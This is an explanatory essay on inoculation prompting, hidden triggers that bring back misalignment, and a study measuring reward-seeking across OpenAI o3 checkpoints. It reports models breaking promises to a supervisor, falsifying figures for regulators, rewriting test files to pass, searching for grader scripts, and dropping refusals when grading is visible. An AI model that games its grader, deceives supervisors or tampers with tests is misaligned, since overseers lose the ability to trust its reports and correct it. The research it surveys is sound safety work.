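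In these experiments, the model trained on answers it had not written. In Anthropic's reinforcement learning, a model presumably trains on its own answers, and it reasons before giving them. Dubiński and colleagues imitated both conditions with a set of trivia questions and deliberately wrong answers. The table shows how often the finetuned models gave misaligned answers to the eight standard questions when the exact inoculation prompt was present.

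| Model | Training answers | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Written by another model | 21.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | Its own | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Another model's, written without reasoning | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Another model's, with the reasoning deleted | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Another model's, with the reasoning included | 3.1% |

When GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers, prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt no longer had any effect. DeepSeek-V3.1 also benefited from training on its own answers, but Qwen3-32B did not. So these conditions reduce the problem but don't reliably remove it. Dubiński and colleagues did not test full reinforcement learning.

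The invented token didn't confine the behaviour either. When O'Brien and colleagues left out the token and told their model in ordinary English that it was in "quarantine mode", risky advice rose from 21 to 51 per cent. "Sandbox" and "simulation" raised it to 38 and 43 per cent. None of these prompts had any effect before the finetuning on risky advice.

Triggers are hard to predict from their wording. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, found that a prompt is more likely to bring the behaviour back if the model's internal activity resembles its activity under the inoculation prompt. Similarity in wording predicted this less completely. This may be why a prompt with the opposite meaning can work as a trigger. "Never adopt unexpected characters" may put the model in much the same state as "adopt an unexpected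 character".

Two other projects try to keep users from triggering the unwanted trait. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) replaces the English inoculation prompt with a token that researchers first train on about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the trait. They then delete the token from the released model so that nobody can type it. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) pairs the clean examples in a dataset with a variety of other prompts, including ones that negate the inoculation prompt. This trains the model to behave well under text that resembles a trigger.

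### Purpose, surprise or cue

Researchers have offered three explanations for these results. The model may infer a benign purpose behind the bad answers and so find no malice to imitate. The added text may make the answers less surprising, so that training changes the model less. Or the model may learn the bad behaviour in full but tie it to a cue that is absent from the standard tests. All three predict good behaviour when the added text is gone, so the original comparison can't separate them, though other experiments can.

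| What researchers changed | Benign purpose predicts | Less surprise predicts | A cue predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text demands malice and gives no innocent reason | No protection | Protection | Protection | Protection |
| Training text is irrelevant to the behaviour | No protection | No protection | Protection | Little protection |
| Test prompt resembles the training text but means the opposite | Good behaviour | Nothing definite | Bad behaviour | Often bad behaviour |

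The benign-purpose explanation fits the educational data best, since those users gave innocent reasons. But the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" gives no innocent reason and protected the model at least as well. Small changes of wording also matter more than they would if the model were weighing reasons. Tan and colleagues found that "You are evil" protected much less than prompts with the word "malicious". In a test where training on lists of numbers passes on a fondness for owls, a prompt about hating owls prevented this, but a prompt about loving birds did not.

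These results are consistent with a broader version of the idea, in which the text only needs to account for the answers, whether with a good reason or a bad one. This is hard to distinguish from the explanation by surprise, because text that accounts for an answer also makes it more probable. A direct test would compare two prompts that make the insecure code equally probable, one with an innocent reason and one without, to see whether the innocent reason gives extra protection.

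Several results directly support the surprise explanation. Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly each candidate prompt brought out the unwanted behaviour before training. Prompts that brought it out more strongly gave more protection, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four settings. Tan and colleagues found that "You are Alice" worked as an inoculation prompt for German answers only after the model had been taught that Alice speaks German. Dubiński and colleagues found more conditional misalignment when the training answers were less probable to the model beforehand, which would explain why a model's own answers usually do less harm.

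There are exceptions. Three prompts that strongly elicited flattery in Wichers's tests gave little protection against it. In the same tests, no prompt made the untrained Qwen 2 cheat, yet some protected it well. Those prompts may have made cheating more probable without making it common enough to observe. Grant and colleagues tested a different defence, which adds the "evil" direction to the model's internal activity during training. At their usual setting, it raised the loss and still protected the model, so lower surprise can't be the only way to protect a model.

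The cue explanation fails in its simplest form, because a cue alone gives little protection. O'Brien and colleagues trained one model with the quarantine system prompt but without the documents that gave it meaning, and the model's misalignment did not fall. But only the cue explanation predicts that harmless or opposite prompts will bring the behaviour back. It also accounts for misalignment that stays hidden without any added reason. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, which showed GPT-4o where the bad behaviour didn't belong but gave no excuse for the code. Even with 90 per cent insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of the standard questions. A system prompt requesting answers in the form of a Python string raised this to 25 per cent.

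The reasoning results give at most limited support to benign purpose. Writing "the user wants a wrong answer" does supply an innocent reason, but most of the reduction in DeepSeek-V3.1, from 18.4 to 6.3 per cent, occurred even when the training data left the reasoning out. Only the last 3.2 points depended on the content of the reasoning.

The surprise and cue explanations together fit the evidence best. Dubiński and colleagues propose that finetuning changes both a model's general tendencies and its tendencies in particular contexts. If the prompt already makes the bad answers likely, finetuning changes the general tendencies less, and some of what the model still learns becomes tied to that context. A small experiment they cite, by Joseph Bejjani (2026), is consistent with this, since the prompts that best prevented misalignment also triggered it most strongly afterwards. This doesn't rule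 out that models infer purposes, but the educational comparison is no longer strong evidence that they do.

### Putting the purpose in writing

An inoculation prompt gives a reason for one batch of bad examples and is then removed. Developers also write down what they want from a model in general. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, and organised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need to understand intentions and values so that they can use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining subject to human oversight.

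Faithfulness to intent is the foundation of OpenAI's updated model guidelines. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, models should understand what users, developers and OpenAI intend instead of simply following instructions literally. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new section on how models should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want.

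The Spec also limits this kind of inference. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the example of someone comparing job offers. The model may use a priority the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes the assumption visible and lets the person correct it, as Alice could when her robot asked about lava. But it should not adopt a one-sided view of a question merely because it thinks the person wants to hear one. This distinction resembles the one between inferring what a selector intends and tracking what she accepts.

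OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't fully follow the revised Spec, and is exploring training methods to help them internalise its principles. Whether stated reasons improve training is a separate question from whether the reasons are good. O'Brien and colleagues' experiment is relevant to the first question because they varied what their documents said about quarantine mode. In some versions, it made an AI system relate every answer to baking or to the Golden Gate Bridge, and in another it had no effect on behaviour.

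These documents did not explain the unsafe behaviour, yet they lowered broad misalignment by an average of 13 percentage points, compared with 20 for documents that did explain it. For risky advice, the reductions were 9 and 31.5 points. The content of the explanation therefore mattered, but documents without it still produced a good part of the benefit. In reinforcement learning, the irrelevant documents failed to contain the behaviour, which is better evidence that the content matters.

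Among models trained on different amounts of explanatory documents, risky advice was least common with 300 million tokens, at 26 per cent, and rose to 38 per cent with 1.8 billion. Each document describes misbehaviour and also restricts it to one mode. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that with enough repetition models learn the misbehaviour more strongly than the restriction, since other researchers have found that models learn negations and conditions poorly from this kind of text. They also cite *Teaching Claude why* and *Model spec midtraining*, both from May 2026, as evidence that training before finetuning can affect how safety behaviour generalises.

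A written purpose usually comes with examples, and their selection matters too. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the longer discussion of the letter and spirit of instructions, but complains that in many of the new examples, several considerations already point to the same answer. Such examples can't teach a model what to do when the five values conflict, because they don't show which value should take priority.

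## OpenAI o3 checkpoints that choose between grader and developer

Mowshowitz's complaint about OpenAI's examples applies to testing as well as teaching. If every consideration in a test points to the same answer, the test can't show which consideration the model puts first. In reinforcement learning, a model can learn to follow what the developer intends or what earns reward from the *grader*, the automated process that scores a model's outputs in training or testing. As long as the grader rewards what the developer intended, both kinds of model behave identically.

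Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, told the two apart by changing what models believed about the grader and the developer. The researchers work at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests AI models. They mainly studied four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, copies saved at different stages of its reinforcement learning. Later checkpoints sided with the grader more often.

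*Reward-seeking* means basing behaviour on beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model can score highly without doing this. The model that learned to write tangled programs, for example, needed no idea of who or what would check them. A reward-seeker may value the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. A model can also be more of a reward-seeker on one kind of task than on another.

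### Why more training examples don't help

A teacher who worries that a learner has confused strawberries with red fruit can show it a cherry and say that it isn't a strawberry. Developers do the same when they add training cases where the right goal and the wrong one lead to different behaviour. But in reinforcement learning, the grader scores every added case. A reward-seeker that correctly predicts what the grader will reward gets full marks, so it is not penalised. If the developer improves the grader, the reward-seeker adjusts to the improved version.

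Christiano (2026), in the lecture series *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, says that when developers penalise models for cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping.

The difference starts to matter when there is no grader, because a reward-seeker then has no incentive to do the work well, or when the grader can't judge the work, because a reward-seeker will then settle for work that looks right. Alignment tests are unlikely to reveal this, because a reward-seeker that expects a test to reward honesty will be honest during the test.

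A model's written reasoning only partly reveals whether it is trying to please the grader. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two of the o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but acted to please it in 39 to 42 per cent. In one transcript, the user asked for an odd number, but a note in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model chose to satisfy the grader. Højmark and colleagues therefore looked for a test that doesn't depend on what the model writes. They asked whether the model would have behaved differently if it had held different beliefs about its grader.

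### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Python programmers can build a list with a compact expression called a list comprehension or with a loop that adds one item at a time. Both work, so a model's choice between them can reveal whose preference it follows. The researchers finetuned one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewards comprehensions and OpenAI's leadership insists on loops. They finetuned a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Then they gave both copies the same programming tasks, which mentioned neither preference, and counted the comprehensions each copy wrote.

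The documents imitate blog posts, internal memos, news articles and academic papers. There are about 4,600 documents for each party and 20 million tokens for each copy of the model. They describe only what each party rewards. If they had described AI models writing comprehensions, the copy might have imitated those models, and its behaviour would not have been evidence of the grader's influence. The researchers also matched the length of the two sets.

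Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but a model might not believe that OpenAI's executives care about loops, or it might recognise the test. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. In another, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote code in the user's style. A reward-seeker that sides with users in this way looks just like a model that serves them.

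To measure the effect, Højmark and colleagues compare how often a style such as comprehensions appears in each copy's answers. Write *p* for its rate in the copy that believes the grader prefers it, and *q* for its rate in the copy that believes the developer prefers it. The contrastive gap is

$$\text{gap}=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Each term is the logarithm of the odds that an answer uses the style. A positive gap means the grader influences the model's answers more than the developer does. A gap of zero can mean that neither has any influence or that both have equal influence, so the method measures only their relative influence.

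This logarithmic scale adjusts for styles that are already common or rare. A model that uses comprehensions 98 per cent of the time can't use them much more, so a rise from 98 to 99.3 per cent counts as much as a rise from 50 to 73 per cent.

### When following the grader is a way of serving users

An earlier version of the experiment, which described only one party's preference, couldn't identify which party a model was trying to please. The researchers had trained versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, each to please a particular party. The versions changed their style by about the same amount whichever party the documents used for further finetuning described. For example, the version trained to please OpenAI's leadership switched to comprehensions after finetuning on documents about a fictional European regulation that requires them. In its reasoning, it concluded that the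 leadership would want to comply with European law.

When a model learns what one party wants, it revises its beliefs about what another party wants. Højmark and colleagues call this *belief transfer*. Belief transfer makes a simple test of reward-seeking ambiguous. Suppose a model cares only about its users, doesn't know which style they like, and expects graders and users to agree about style 9 times out of 10. When it learns that the grader rewards comprehensions, it becomes 90 per cent sure that users like them too. It then writes comprehensions to please its users, and a reward-seeker would also write them, to please the grader.

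Inferring what users want from the grader's preferences is helpful, and a model that didn't do it would ignore useful information. Hadfield-Menell's robot makes the same kind of inference when it treats a reward function as evidence of what its designer wanted. If the documents also describe users who prefer loops, the two motives lead to different code. The model that cares about users no longer needs to guess from the grader's preferences, so it writes loops, while the reward-seeker still writes comprehensions.

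Some of the transfer may be a side effect of the finetuning, in which the model learns one party's preference and also attributes it to another. The contrast guards against this too, because the documents give each party its own preference.

### A check on models with a known target

To check that the method didn't always point to the grader, the researchers first tried it on the three versions of gpt-oss-120b whose targets they knew: one aimed to please users, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right target for all three. For example, the version that aimed to please the grader used comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when the grader preferred them and users preferred loops than when those preferences were reversed.

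On three other sets of tasks, the version that was supposed to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The original gpt-oss-120b favoured the grader before this training, which moved it towards users on all four sets, but not far enough on these three to reverse that preference. The method therefore detected the change correctly even where it got the final target wrong, so it is better suited to comparing two stages of a model than to judging one model on its own. If one set of documents is more persuasive than the other, that could bias a single measurement, but much of the bias should cancel when both stages are given the same documents.

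### Four stages of one training run

The o3 checkpoints came from a reinforcement learning run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers used three coding style choices: comprehensions or loops, double or single quotation marks, and catching errors or letting the program stop. They compared four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law, which served as a control because a coding model has little reason to care about it. Testing all six pairs of parties with each style choice in both directions required 36 finetuned copies of each checkpoint.

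The researchers tested these copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. Ten involved a moral conflict, such as whether to disable a safety monitor, but they measured only the coding style. The researchers expected ambiguous situations to make a model think more about what the grader wanted.

Averaged over the 14 sets, the gap in the grader's favour over each of the three other parties grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest. The table gives the probability that each gap grew, for the average and for the four sets without an added safety scenario from the group of ten.

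| Coding tasks | Grader against users | Grader against leadership | Grader against European law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 14 sets | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Short Python problems | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Coding after a promise | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Coding with an ethical dilemma | 0.171 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| Longer programming exercises | 0.658 | 0.806 | 0.598 |

The results vary a good deal around the average. On the ethical dilemmas, the gap between grader and users probably shrank. On the ten added sets, 20 of the 30 comparisons gave a probability above 0.95. Gaps between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little, although the gap between users and European law probably also grew (probability 0.980).

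These probabilities account for the limited number of answers but not for chance differences between finetuning runs, because the researchers trained each copy only once. When they repeated one condition five times on a smaller model, the rate of comprehensions varied by at most 6 percentage points. The five sets of documents overlapped by more than 80 per cent, so the true variation is probably larger.

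### A promise to a supervisor

Quotation marks don't matter much, so Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. In one set of tasks, a model can finish its work only with a particular editing tool, but to get access it has to promise a supervisor that it will never use that tool. It can then keep the promise and report failure, or break the promise and complete the task.

One copy of each checkpoint learned from documents in which the grader rewards completing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy learned from documents in which these two preferences were swapped.

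| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The early checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise are about twice as high when it believes the grader rewards completion as when it believes the opposite. For the late checkpoint, they are about 68 times as high.

The late checkpoint broke the promise about as often before it learned from any documents as it did after learning that the grader rewards completion, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. Believing that the grader rewards honesty nearly stopped it from breaking promises, even though the leadership in that condition wanted the task finished. The late checkpoint therefore followed the grader over the leadership both when that meant lying and when it meant being honest.

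In one transcript, which the researchers picked because it is unusually clear, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run unit tests, that an honest report of failure wouldn't pass them, and that it should make the promise and break it. In a second set of tasks, a model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies figures in a report to regulators. Beliefs about the grader again had only a slight effect on the early checkpoint's behaviour but a large effect on the late checkpoint's.

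### Models trained to exploit their tests

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models it had trained to write code by rewarding them for passing unit tests. Both had learned to change the test files instead of solving the problem. A model could learn this as a narrow trick, without learning to satisfy graders in general. If so, whether it uses list comprehensions should depend on the grader no more than before.

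The version of gpt-oss-120b that exploited its tests depended on the grader more than the original did. On short Python problems, the average gap in comprehension use between the two beliefs was 33 percentage points for the original and 86 for the version that exploited its tests. For Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. Redwood had separately reported that gpt-oss-120b learned to exploit tests faster and reasoned about reward more openly, which fits the difference.

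The invented documents never mentioned test files, so the result suggests the models had learned something broader than one trick. But no model in the comparison received the same training on tests it couldn't cheat, so the rise could come from learning to exploit the tests or just from more reinforcement learning on graded code.

### Other explanations for the trend

A later checkpoint might seem more responsive to the grader only because it recalls the documents better. When asked directly, every checkpoint could recall what the grader preferred. But during the coding tasks, the late checkpoint mentioned the documents more often than the early one, even when they reasoned at similar length.

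The researchers therefore recalculated the gap using only answers in which the model's reasoning recalled the preferences correctly. The gap still grew against all three other parties, with a probability of at least 0.997. But this filter removed nearly 99 per cent or more of the early checkpoint's answers on each of the ten added sets, and at most eight of the 14 sets had enough answers left for any comparison.

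More training may also have made it easier for the model to believe that graders care about coding style and harder to believe that executives do. A model that served the leadership but doubted the documents about it might use the grader's taste as a clue instead, and belief transfer would return. The late checkpoint rated the documents 0.2 to 0.9 points less realistic than the early one did, on a scale from 1 to 20, with similar drops for all four parties. Højmark and colleagues consider this weak evidence, since a model's rating may not match how firmly it absorbed a document in training.

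They didn't test whether the late checkpoint had simply become more responsive to anything connected with code. They suggest testing this with a conflict between the grader and Python's official style guide, which has more to do with code than the grader does. The honesty results make this explanation less likely because they involve keeping a promise, which is not a coding convention.

### Why varied training may favour attention to the grader

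Whether a trait spreads during reinforcement learning depends on whether it tends to accompany high reward, and it can spread without earning any reward itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait spreads through a population. In its simplest form, the equation is

$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}$$

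Here *z* is 1 for an answer with the trait and 0 for one without it, *w* is the factor by which training multiplies that answer's frequency, and a bar means an average. Suppose a model considers the grader in 20 per cent of its answers, and training multiplies the frequency of those answers by 1.5 and leaves the others unchanged. The covariance of *w* and *z* is 0.08 and the average of *w* is 1.1. Dividing the first by the second gives a rise of about 7 percentage points, to 27 per cent. In a simulation where the reward formula did not include a trait, the trait became more common when it happened to accompany good answers and less common when it accompanied bad ones.

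Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers verified the framework on a range of models and training setups.

*Physics of RL*, an essay based on a mathematical toy model, proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A small calculation shows why this could happen. Suppose training runs for 100 rounds in total, and each round multiplies the weight of any successful strategy by 1.2. Each environment has a local trick that works nowhere else, while reasoning about the grader works everywhere and carries over fully between environments. The model starts out a million times more likely to use the local trick than to reason about the grader.

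With a single environment, both strategies gain equally, so the odds stay at a million to one against reasoning about the grader. With two environments and 50 rounds in each, the odds against it fall to about 110 to 1. With ten environments, each local trick gains only a factor of 1.2¹⁰, or about 6, while reasoning about the grader gains 1.2¹⁰⁰, or about 83 million. Reasoning about the grader is then 13 times as likely as the local trick.

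In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, too, reward-seeking can start out rarer and still dominate after training, as long as the training is varied enough.

Doing what the developer intends also works across environments, so variety alone doesn't favour following the grader over following the developer. The grader's mistakes do favour following the grader. In the same calculation, suppose the model starts out 100 times more likely to follow the developer than the grader, and 5 per cent of rounds reward something the developer didn't want. Each of those rounds multiplies the odds of following the grader by 1.2, so the two become equally likely after about 500 rounds. If the grader made half as many mistakes, this would take twice as long.

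Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* cautions that reward-seeking is only one of several related motivations that training might favour, and that it is far from certain any of them will arise. One reason for doubt is that inoculation prompts can help a well-meaning model score nearly as well as a reward-seeker.

Good traits may spread in the same way. OpenAI reports evidence that reinforcement learning on conversations that call for honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare can improve behaviour more broadly. This is encouraging, but a model that expects graders to reward honesty would also improve. Repeating the promise experiment on a model trained this way could help distinguish the two explanations.

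### From invented documents to ordinary training

None of the o3 checkpoints had safety training, so the results don't show whether a model would follow the grader or the developer after OpenAI had prepared it for release. The rising trend comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. On more complex tasks, models often failed to use what they had learned from the documents. A small gap on those tasks could mean that a model doesn't seek reward, or only that it didn't think of the grader's preference.

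Yudkowsky's strawberry machine uses the labels to work out what its labeller accepts. The o3 checkpoints got their beliefs about the grader from documents, so the experiment tests what a model does with such a belief, not how it forms one. In ordinary training, a model would have to infer what the grader rewards from its scores and from clues in the task. On some tests of reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints did look for such clues, searching for the grader or opening its script in up to a third of samples.

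Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's findings on a newer model, Claude Fable 5. The model's internal activity differed between environments that are easy to cheat in and those that are harder, and reasoning about graders that the model did not write out grew during training. When the researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. These findings suggest that a model can form a representation of its grader in ordinary training, without invented documents, and act on it. Wen's study of misled raters had no evidence of this kind.

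How far such behaviour spreads may depend on whether a task looks graded. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment by Qi and colleagues at Anthropic, who trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. The model cheated on graded tasks but still refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. It stopped refusing when it was told in the prompt that it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible.

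This might mean that the model was trying to please the grader, or that signs of grading had become a cue for bad behaviour, like the prompts that brought misalignment back in inoculated models. The o3 results are harder to explain by a cue alone, because the late checkpoint faced the same task with both sets of beliefs and kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

The method also requires models to believe the documents. The researchers searched about 80,000 samples for any in which a model wrote that it suspected someone had planted the information as a test, and found no clear case. A model could still have doubts it doesn't write down, and more capable models may notice that someone has altered their beliefs and hide their real preferences.

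Finding out whether the trend continues in OpenAI's newer models may depend on how much outside researchers can see. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced that four organisations, including Apollo, would evaluate its models from inside the company. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Apollo's task includes checking whether training rewarded models for secretly working against their developers' intentions.

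In early December, Alexander Meinke, who leads research at Apollo and supervised the o3 study, complained that OpenAI had limited the evaluation to part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. He said evaluators had access to the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, along with its transcripts and monitors, and that Apollo could ask for more. Nightingale, an AI safety non-profit, considers the access insufficient and expects Apollo will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.
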